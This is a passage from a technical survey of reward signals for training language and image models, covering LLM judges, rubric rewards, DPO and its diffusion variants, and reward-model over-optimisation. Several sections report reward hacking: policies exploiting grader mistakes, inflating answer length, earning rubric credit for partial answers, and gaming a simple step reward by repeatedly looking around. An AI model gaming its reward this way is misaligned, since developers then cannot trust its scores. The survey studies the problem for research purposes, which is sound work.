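The PaLM 2 judge gave its rating immediately. Newer models can reason at length about the output before rating it, which should help most on difficult problems. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested this with a method they call RLLM. They trained a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated for a simple program to check. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a score.

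The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions and its accuracy on a set of physics problems. Training did not include physics.

| Scorer used in training | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, reward model, 8B parameters | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, reward model, 7B | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted judge | 35.7% | 15.7% |
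| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted judge | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted judge | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted judge | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained judge | 43.4% | 18.8% |

In mathematics, the prompted Qwen3-32B judge added 6.7 points, while the best conventional reward model added less than one. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge also beat reward models four times as large, so size doesn't explain the whole difference. The Llama judge, an older model not built for long reasoning, was no better than the reward models. In physics, however, Skywork's reward model did slightly better than either of the large prompted judges.

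The tests on open-ended requests are closer to ordinary RLHF, because whether a proof or a calculation is correct isn't really a matter of preference. In these tests, Qwen3-1.7B judged pairs of its own responses to 1,000 real users' prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, its length-corrected win rate rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% when it was trained with Skywork's reward model. On the creative-writing part of another test, ArenaHard 2.0, it reached 14.7%, compared with 15.8% with Athene, an older reward model. A small prompted judge thus roughly matched reward models several times its size. However, other language models decided which responses won, so part of the gain could be due to preferences that language models share.

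### When the judge is itself trained

The best result in the table needed a trained judge, so it did not skip the second stage. Aggarwal and colleagues had the policy write 16 solutions to each problem, and GPT-OSS-120B marked each one right or wrong. This gave a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They trained Qwen3-32B on these with the recipe from *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which treats judging as a task with a checkable answer. The judge reasons and gives a score, and its reward is 1 if the score matches the label and 0 otherwise. No person labelled anything, but the training run used 128 GPUs and depended on outputs from the particular policy that the judge would score.

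Training the judge added 1.5 points to the policy's average, far less than the prompted judge had already added, and the prompted judge did better on one of the five competitions. The gain also disappeared when the judge learned from another model's solutions. The policy reached 41.1% with examples written by Llama-3.1-8B and 40.4% with examples written by the stronger Qwen3-8B, both below the 41.9% from prompting alone. Both judges had become more accurate on examples like those they had trained on, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have chosen the wrong judge.

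Training the 1.7-billion-parameter judge on the policy's own solutions didn't help either, and the policy's average fell from 38.8% to 37.8%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found large gains from training a judge no bigger than its policy, so this result may not hold for other tasks and training recipes. Still, in these experiments, training helped only when the judge was much stronger than the policy and was trained on that policy's outputs, so a developer who can't meet both conditions is better off prompting a general-purpose model.

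### Scoring against a written rubric

A rating from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what matters, whereas a rubric spells it out. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had stronger language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually from a reference answer. Each criterion carried a label, which they turned into a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

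r = (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights)

If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. In a simpler variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. This variant worked best, perhaps because fixed weights are hard to set well.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and held out 1,000 for the test.

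| What the judge received besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing more than the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The plain rating in the top row is essentially direct RLAIF, and it did much worse than any rubric. But the best rubrics drew on reference answers, so an expert still has to write good answers instead of comparing outputs. A rubric written without reference answers was barely better than showing the judge the reference answer.

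GPT-4o-mini also graded the policies in Gunjal and colleagues' evaluations. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes during training could therefore have benefited from the same mistakes in the test, even though the criteria came from physicians.

### A yes-or-no question for every step

An agent that carries out a task in fifty steps usually gets one reward at the end, and GRPO then treats every step alike. If all attempts at a task fail, their rewards are equal and the policy learns almost nothing from them. The usual remedy is to score each step with a process reward model, which normally has to be trained on labelled steps. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces this trained model with Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, and calls the method DM-PRM.

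Once an attempt is over, the program sends Jev the log and asks of each step whether it made progress towards completing the task. The answer p becomes a credit

c = (p − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all attempts at that task. The program multiplies the credit by a weight and adds it to the step's advantage. If the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.20, opening a fridge that might hold the missing potato, with p = 0.45, earns a credit of 1.5. Looking around again, with p = 0.09, earns −0.3.

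The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The figures are success rates after 150 rounds of training.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with Jev's step scores | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |

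The improvement over GRPO is large, but GiGPO achieves much of it without a judge by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation. Most of WebShop's test goals also occur in its training set. On goals not used in training, GRPO reached 69.2% and the version with step scores reached 77.0%, in one run each.

The content of Jev's answers mattered. Fan and colleagues tried replacing Jev with a simple rule that gave credit for any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The policy learned to keep looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 rounds, it solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 72.1% with Jev.

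DM-PRM supports a narrower claim than direct RLAIF does. The program still checks whether the task succeeded, and Jev only adds to that reward, so the method replaces a trained process reward model, not a model of human preferences. Jev is also closed, and Fan and colleagues don't know what data it learned from. Its developer may well have trained it on similar judgements.

### What each score costs

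A conventional reward model adds little compute per output, whereas a judge may write several paragraphs before scoring one. RLAIF with a reward model needs the judge only once, to label a dataset, so the developer can use a large model for it. Direct RLAIF runs the judge on every output at every training step. For this reason, Lee and colleagues used their smallest model as the direct judge. On pairs of summaries, its choices matched people's 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for their largest model.

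Judging can still be inexpensive. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge fees for 50 training steps on roughly 320 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. Fan and colleagues paid under $20 per ALFWorld run, and scoring took less than 2% of the training time. They also found that, on tasks that involve finding the faulty step in a solution, Jev cost $0.06 to $0.73 per thousand solutions, while Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, cost $10.70 to $27.20. The comparison covers price and speed, and doesn't establish that the two judge equally well.

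Comparing outputs takes more calls to the judge than rating them one at a time. Rating eight responses to a prompt separately takes eight calls. Comparing one randomly chosen response with each of the others, in both orders, takes 14, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests on the hard prompts of ArenaHard 2.0, the starting policy won 6.4% of the time. After training, it won 5.3% with separate ratings, 6.3% with the 14-call method, and 8.5% with all pairs. On AlpacaEval, even separate ratings helped. The objection to the number of calls is therefore strongest for difficult open-ended requests, where methods that use fewer calls may not work.

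### How much the wording matters

Small changes to the judge's prompt had little effect on its agreement with people in Lee and colleagues' tests. For summaries, agreement stayed between 75.7% and 78.0% for ten of eleven prompts, which differed in how detailed the instructions were, how many examples they included and whether the judge was asked to explain its reasoning first. The other prompt had eight worked examples, and agreement fell to 69.8%. Asking for an explanation generally helped a little, while extra examples helped only in judging harmlessness.

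Fan and colleagues trained another policy with a reworded question. After 60 rounds, its success rate was about the same as the first policy's in familiar rooms (72.9% against 72.1%) but lower in new ones (77.1% against 82.9%). Each wording was run only once, so chance could explain some of that difference.

In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev gave purchases low scores and searches high ones, and the policy learned to browse instead of buy. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts within three rounds. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases. They also chose the final question from four candidates by testing them on scripted episodes with known good and bad steps. A prompt replaces the training labels, but the developer still needs some examples with known answers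 to test it.

What the prompt asks for matters far more than its phrasing. In the HealthBench experiment, the score ranged from 23.9% to 35.9% with the same judge and policy.

### The judge's own biases

Judges that compare two outputs often favour one position, and Lee and colleagues found this especially in small models. They asked each question twice with the order reversed and averaged the answers. Rating outputs separately avoids the problem. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ten judge models on up to three datasets, and in every case ratings matched human choices more often than direct comparisons did. With Llama-3.1-405B, ratings of summaries matched human choices 79.3% of the time and comparisons 72.8%. They scored the two orders separately, so position bias counted fully against the comparisons. This may be why their result seems to contradict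 the ArenaHard one, where comparisons worked better.

Length is harder to deal with. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges on the same medical rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the gap between the best and worst judges was about half the gain from training with the best one. In a test that limited answers to about 4,000 characters, 4% of answers hit the limit before training, compared with 43% after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 97% with GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini training cut that share to 0.2%, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

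Answers became a third shorter in *Autorubric*'s experiment, so longer answers aren't inevitable. When answers do get longer, a poor judge doesn't fully explain it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked judges against a panel of three leading models. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel 92% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 83%.

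They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each judge and looked at the criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run. Typically, the judge had given credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or that only implied what was required. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore removes much of this problem but costs more.

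A general-purpose judge doesn't correct a one-sided rubric. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without one. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. They consider this imbalance a plausible cause of the problem but did not test it by changing the weights. Human judges might not reach the same verdict as the panel did without the rubric.

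A developer can also combine judges. Liu and colleagues found that averaging two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307 on HealthBench, lower than using the better judge alone. Their improved version computes an average rating from each judge's probabilities, much as direct RLAIF does, and gives a judge less weight when its probabilities are spread over several ratings. It also leaves out answers on which the judges strongly disagree. This raised the score to 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, the score rose only from 0.406 to 0.412.

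## The case for no scorer: learning directly from comparisons

A prompted judge removes the need to train a reward model, but it still has to score every output. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the scorer too and learns directly from the human comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the formula for the ideal RLHF policy.

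### Solving for the reward

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for this policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term compares how likely the best policy and the reference model are to write the response. The second term is the obstacle, because nobody can compute Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, that difference is

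[β log(π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + β log Z(x)]

and β log Z(x) cancels. Everything left is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step replaces the unknown π_opt with the policy in training, π_θ, and puts the difference into the loss that InstructGPT's reward model used:

loss = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

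The quantity β log(π_θ / π_ref) now does the job of the score, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward.

We can check this with the earlier example of two possible responses, where β = 1 and scores of 1.2 and 0.4 moved the ideal policy from 50% each to 69% and 31%. The log-ratios are log(0.69 / 0.50) = 0.32 and log(0.31 / 0.50) = −0.48, which differ by 0.8, just as the scores did. The log-ratios don't recover the original scores, but the difference is enough, because rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, so in principle DPO loses nothing by having no separate scorer.

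### One comparison with numbers

Suppose β = 0.1. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the implied chance that the preferred response wins is σ(0) = 0.5. Some time later, the log-ratio is +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is now about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred response, and only 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The implied chance is

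σ(0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × (−1)) = σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55

and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60. The policy has moved a long way for a small change in the predicted preference, because a low β means a weak KL penalty. For the implied chance to reach 0.69, the log-ratios would have to differ by 8. At +4 and −4, for instance, the preferred response would be about 55 times as likely as at the start.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's weight is β times the probability that the policy implicitly gives to the wrong choice, here 0.1 × 0.45, so pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

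The policy generates no text during training, which saves a lot of computing. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF. Ideally, the responses in the comparisons come from the reference model. For developers using someone else's comparisons, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred responses with supervised learning, which brings it closer to the data.

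### Diffusion-DPO: comparing denoising errors

The DPO loss needs the probability of a finished output, which is intractable for a diffusion model. Researchers at Salesforce and elsewhere got around this with Diffusion-DPO, which defines the reward over the whole denoising path and uses Jensen's inequality to derive an upper bound on the loss. The bound is an average over single denoising steps, so training can use one randomly chosen step at a time. The method also approximates the log-probability of each step with the denoising error, which a diffusion model's original training reduces.

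For each pair of pictures, training then works as follows:

1. The program picks a noise level and adds noise to both pictures.
2. The policy and the frozen reference model each predict the noise in both.
3. For each picture, the program subtracts the reference model's squared error from the policy's. The result is d_w for the preferred picture and d_l for the rejected one.
4. The loss is −log σ(−k × (d_w − d_l)), where k combines β, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level.

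A negative d means the policy restores that picture better than the reference model does. Suppose k is 1,000 and the reference model's error is 0.100 on both pictures. If the policy's errors are 0.099 on the preferred picture and 0.101 on the rejected one, then d_w − d_l is −0.002 and the implied chance that the preferred picture wins is σ(2), or 0.88.

In the main experiment, described in Salesforce's *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences*, researchers trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on Pick-a-Pic, a later version of the dataset behind PickScore. They left out the roughly 12% of pairs without a clear winner. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which filtered the data the same way, reports 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. Five people judged each pair of test pictures, and the majority preferred the Salesforce model to the original SDXL about two thirds of the time, on sets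 of 1,632 and 800 prompts.

Salesforce also compared the model with two commercial generators of the time. The original SDXL won 42% of comparisons against Midjourney 5.1 on 346 prompts, and the trained version won 51%. Training raised the share against Meta's Emu from 39% to 46% on 200 prompts. With so few prompts, neither 51% nor 46% is clearly different from an even split. The generators also differ in their training data, so these results mostly show how much SDXL improved, and nine points is a large gain from one offline training run.

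The pictures in the Pick-a-Pic dataset came from other generators, many of them weaker than SDXL. Lu and colleagues found that supervised training on the preferred pictures improved the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made SDXL worse, because SDXL already produced better pictures than these. Diffusion-DPO improved SDXL with the same dataset. So a policy can apparently learn what people prefer from the difference between two pictures, even when its own pictures are already better than both.

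### D3PO: treating each denoising step as an action

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, kept the probabilities exact by working with single steps, as DDPO does. Applying DPO to a whole path of 20 to 50 noisy pictures would have needed more than 100 GB of GPU memory. Their method, D3PO, replaces the reward of the finished picture with Q(s, a), the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Here s is the current noisy picture and a is the next, slightly cleaner one. The DPO derivation then gives

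Q(s, a) = β log(π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

and the loss for one step is the DPO loss with these log-ratios.

People can't judge half-finished pictures, so they compare only the final ones. D3PO assumes that if a person prefers a picture, every denoising step that led to it was better than the matching step for the other picture. With 20 steps, one judgement therefore provides 20 training examples.

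The formula for Q leaves out the normalising constant, which now depends on the noisy picture. The two paths start from the same noise, so the constant would cancel anyway at the first step. After that the noisy pictures differ, and the constant cancels only approximately.

In some tests, Yang and colleagues replaced human choices with file size or LAION's aesthetic predictor, and counted the picture with the better score as preferred. DDPO, DPOK and a reward-weighted method received the scores themselves, while D3PO received only the order of each pair. D3PO did nearly as well as the others over 400 rounds of 80 pictures. This shows that the order of two pictures carries most of the information the policy needs, but a consistent scorer is easier to learn from than a group of people who disagree.

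The tests on distorted images are closer to the method's purpose, because no robust reward model existed for them. In each of five rounds, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 1,000 pictures from the prompt "1 hand", and people marked the deformed hands. D3PO treated every unmarked picture as better than every marked one, without ranking the pictures within either group. After each round, the new policy became the reference model for the next. The share of normal hands rose substantially, and the model more often drew the right number of fingers. In a similar test with Anything v5, a generator of anime characters, the share of deformed bodies fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

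In the safety experiment, Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "provocative art", which can lead to either acceptable or explicit images. One person labelled 1,000 images in each of ten rounds, and another checked the labels. By the end, the model consistently produced safe images. These experiments make a good case for skipping the reward model when a developer has one narrow fault to fix that a person can spot at a glance. They don't show that a reward model would have failed, since nobody trained one on the same labels.

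Using D3PO to make pictures match their prompts took more work. In each of ten rounds, the model generated two pictures for each of 4,000 prompts, and 16 people chose between them. That made about 40,000 comparisons, not far below the 64,832 used to train Stiennon and colleagues' reward model for summaries. Leaving out the reward model therefore saved a training stage but not much labelling. Five other people then judged pictures for 300 prompts.

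| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Share of human choices | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 0.04 |
| Supervised, on preferred pictures only | 11.0% | 0.08 |
| Reward-weighted | 18.7% | 0.17 |
| D3PO | 55.7% | 0.27 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so the raters seem to have picked one of four pictures, and chance would give each 25%. D3PO's lead is large, but the human test left out DDPO and DPOK, the stronger methods that use a scorer.

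### Estimating the gradient from votes

DPO depends on a closed-form link between the reward and the best policy. That link holds for a language model because the text so far and the next word determine the next state. It fails when chance also affects the next state, as it does for a robot in gusty wind. Zhang and Ying (2024) proved in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* that a developer can do without a reward model in such cases too.

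Their algorithm, ZPG, uses human preferences to find out which way to change the policy's weights θ. Each update has five steps:

1. The program moves the weights a small distance μ in a random direction v, which gives a slightly different policy.
2. Each of the two policies attempts the task N times, and the program pairs up the attempts.
3. M people judge each pair. The share who prefer the changed policy's attempt is p.
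4. The program converts p into a difference in reward by inverting the preference model. Under Bradley–Terry this is log(p / (1 − p)), so if 60% prefer the changed policy, its attempt is worth about 0.41 more.
5. It averages these differences, multiplies the average by d / μ, where d is the number of weights, and moves the weights by a small multiple of the result along v.

The weights move towards the changed policy if people tend to prefer it, and away from it if they prefer the original. A variant, ZBCPG, changes only some of the weights at a time and has the same guarantee.

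The proof needs three assumptions. First, the chance that a person prefers one attempt over another must depend only on the difference in their rewards, through a known, strictly increasing function. Second, the inverse of this function must not be too steep, so that small errors in p cause only limited errors in the reward. Third, the expected reward must change smoothly with the weights. The Bradley–Terry model meets the first two conditions, but real people may not, because everyone on the panel would have to share one underlying reward and vote independently.

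Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient after T updates is at most of the order of

H d / T + d² √(log M) / √M + H d^1.5 / √N

where H is the number of steps in an attempt. More updates, more judges and more pairs each reduce one of the terms. A small gradient means that no small change to the weights would help much, so the policy may have reached a local optimum that is far from the best one. Zhang and Ying doubt that anyone could prove more in such a general setting.

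To get the squared gradient below ε, the number of human judgements has to be of the order of

d⁸ H³ / ε⁵ × log(d / ε)

Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplies the bound by more than 256. In the test, the policy had only 100 weights, one for each of four moves on each of the 25 squares of a small grid, and each attempt lasted 20 moves. Even at this size, d⁸H³ is 8 × 10¹⁹. The run used far fewer judgements, but still a billion, from 1,000 updates with 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 simulated judges per pair.

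Random disturbances reversed 40% of the moves. ZPG ended with an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for an online version of DPO and −4.13 for ordinary DPO. The reward model had been trained on half as many pairs, all from the untrained policy, so the narrow gap to ZPG isn't strong evidence against reward models. In a variant with another preference model, cutting the panel from 1,000 judges to 100 lowered ZPG's final result only slightly, from 2.13 to 2.02, though training became less steady. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of human queries may make the method impractical and suggest AI feedback as a substitute, which would bring back a judge model.

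A related result gives a stronger guarantee but needs stronger assumptions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) consider tasks with a finite number of states and actions. Their algorithm, BSAD, works backwards from the last step of the task, comparing the possible actions until one is reliably the best. With high probability it finds the exact best policy, and the number of attempts it needs grows much as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward.

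In BSAD, people compare batches of attempts because single comparisons can mislead. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another earns 10 10% of the time and 0.9 otherwise. The risky action averages 1.81, yet it loses 90% of single comparisons. The proof assumes a judge who always identifies the batch with the higher average, which would be hard for a person. Together, the two results establish that a separate reward model isn't mathematically necessary, but neither provides a practical method for an image generator with millions of weights.

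### When the margin grows and the pictures get worse

Practical work since then has mostly concerned a weakness in the Diffusion-DPO loss. Because the loss depends only on the difference between d_w and d_l, it can fall even when the policy gets worse at restoring both pictures. In the example above, errors of 0.099 on the preferred picture and 0.101 on the rejected one gave an implied chance of 0.88. With errors of 0.101 and 0.104, the difference would be −0.003 and the implied chance 0.95, so the loss would be lower although both errors were larger.

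Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, observed this in training Stable Diffusion 1.5. The errors on preferred and rejected pictures both rose, the gap between them widened as intended, and the generated images deteriorated. Their remedy limits how hard training may push against the rejected picture. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors. An update that lowers the first error and raises the second, with weight λ on the rejected picture, changes the preferred picture's error by approximately

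−η × (‖g_w‖² − λ × g_w · g_l)

where η is the step size. The error can't rise, to a first approximation, as long as λ is at most ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l). If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, any λ is safe. With ‖g_w‖² = 1 and g_w · g_l = 2, the limit is 0.5, so the rejected picture gets half its usual weight.

Fu and colleagues save computing by calculating the gradients at the network's output instead of for all its weights. This makes the limit inexact, so they add a safety margin. The change improved automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Ovis-U1, a newer model that also edits pictures. *PrefPI* (2026) reports the same weakness when the policy learns from recorded episodes of behaviour. Training became substantially more stable with a cap on the rejected examples' contribution and fresh reference models and data in each round.

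In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues report what looks like the opposite problem, that rejected pictures became more likely during training with D3PO. The two findings are compatible because a loss that constrains only the difference between the chosen and rejected pictures' likelihoods lets both rise or fall together. The paper's method, RDPO, penalizes any rejected step that becomes more likely than it was under the reference model.

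Wu and colleagues also dispute the assumption that the better finished picture was better at every step. RDPO ranks each step by how much it changes the expected score of the final picture. On prompts about animals, the aesthetic score was 5.79 before training, 6.46 with D3PO, 7.28 with the new ranking and 7.80 with both the new ranking and the penalty. But the ranking comes from a reward model, which D3PO does without, so RDPO improves on D3PO partly by using a reward model again. The scores also come from the same predictors that guided the training.

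### Faster training and adjustable preferences

InPO, by Lu and colleagues, keeps the human comparisons and makes better use of them. Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to a picture, but the policy would probably never have turned that particular noise into that picture. InPO instead runs the sampler backwards from the picture to estimate a noisy version that would have led to it, and trains on that. The table gives median scores on 3,200 prompts and training time on H800 GPUs.

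| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic | PickScore | HPS | CLIP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.35 | 20.72 | 26.65 | 34.28 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.69 | 21.27 | 27.43 | 35.90 | 204.8 |
| InPO | 5.77 | 21.89 | 28.52 | 36.88 | 57.6 |

InPO did better on every score and took about 28% as long. Results with SDXL were more mixed. InPO's pictures scored higher than Diffusion-DPO's 65.8% of the time on HPS, but only 46.9% of the time on CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Sixteen people in a user study favoured InPO. Lu and colleagues warn that the method picks up whatever is in the comparisons. Pick-a-Pic contains violent and pornographic pictures, and training on it can lead to inappropriate or "overly feminine" images.

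Overfitting is another common complaint about DPO. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, reduce it by training only briefly and amplifying the effect when the model generates a picture. At each denoising step, the sampler uses

reference prediction + w × (DPO prediction − reference prediction)

The user can choose the strength w after training. A variant drops the DPO loss and instead trains one copy of the generator on preferred pictures and another on rejected ones, both with the ordinary denoising loss. It then adds the difference between their predictions to the reference prediction. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, both versions beat Diffusion-DPO on preference scores and produce more varied pictures. However, every denoising step needs predictions from two or three networks.

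*Linear-DPO* (2026) extends the approach to flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It also reports higher automatic scores than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though many of the training pictures came from that model or its predecessor.

### Where new comparisons come from

Like a reward model, a dataset of comparisons can become outdated as the policy changes, which *SAIL* (2026) describes as a critical challenge for diffusion models. D3PO avoided this by paying people to judge new pictures in every round. A cheaper option is to let the partly trained policy rank its own new pictures by their implicit reward, β log(π_θ / π_ref). This needs no outside scorer, but any mistake in the implicit reward can feed into the next round.

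Other projects get their comparisons from a predictor. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) generated 500 pictures for each of 135 prompts and used HPSv2 to predict which ones people would prefer. Lu and colleagues relabelled Pick-a-Pic with PickScore and HPS, and the policy's scores on those two predictors rose further. In such cases the loss has no reward term, but a fixed predictor still determines what the policy learns, and its biases end up in the labels. For a developer without human comparisons, DPO mainly changes how training uses a predictor, rather than removing the need for one.

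Developers of large image generators have adopted DPO anyway, because it takes little compute. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports its use in Stable Diffusion 3, and *NextStep-1* (2025) describes a generator whose training ends with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using DPO for the larger-scale preference training and GRPO with a reward model for a small amount of finer adjustment.

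## Does a fixed predictor stay reliable as the policy changes?

A predictor's scores become less reliable as the policy changes, which is why Anthropic retrained its reward model every week and HPSv3++ replaced an older scorer. A developer who keeps a borrowed predictor fixed has to accept this loss of reliability. How much it matters depends on how far the policy can move before the scores become misleading, and on whether a reward model trained for the task would stay reliable for longer.

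### The over-optimisation law

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. A policy from the GPT-3 family generated pairs of responses, and this "gold" model picked the better response in each pair. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, with the proxy's weights fixed, and recorded the gold score along the way.

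The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy, and reward is measured relative to the starting policy's. The number α describes how much true reward the policy gains as it starts to move, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

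As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.5 with natural logarithms. These are round numbers, not measured ones.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), so the policy loses its whole gain at 2.7 times the best distance, whatever α and β are. At twice the best distance, the policy still has 61% of its maximum gain.

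Larger proxies had a lower β and about the same α. If a larger proxy lowered β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and rise from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Best-of-N sampling followed a slightly different formula, d × (α − β × d). Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000, so it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

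"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner than a smaller one, which is reassuring for borrowed predictors. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point. However, the paper compares only two policy sizes and warns that the law may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

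The proxies in this experiment were about as well matched to their task as a reward model can be. They were trained on the policy's own outputs, with noise-free labels from a model with the same architecture. The true reward still fell, so training a reward model for the task once and then freezing it doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a proxy can fail, and two of them matter most here. The simpler one is noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. Picking outputs with high scores then partly means picking outputs with lucky errors, and the expected true gain is

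proxy's gain × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. This is disappointing but harmless, because the true reward still rises whenever the proxy's score does.

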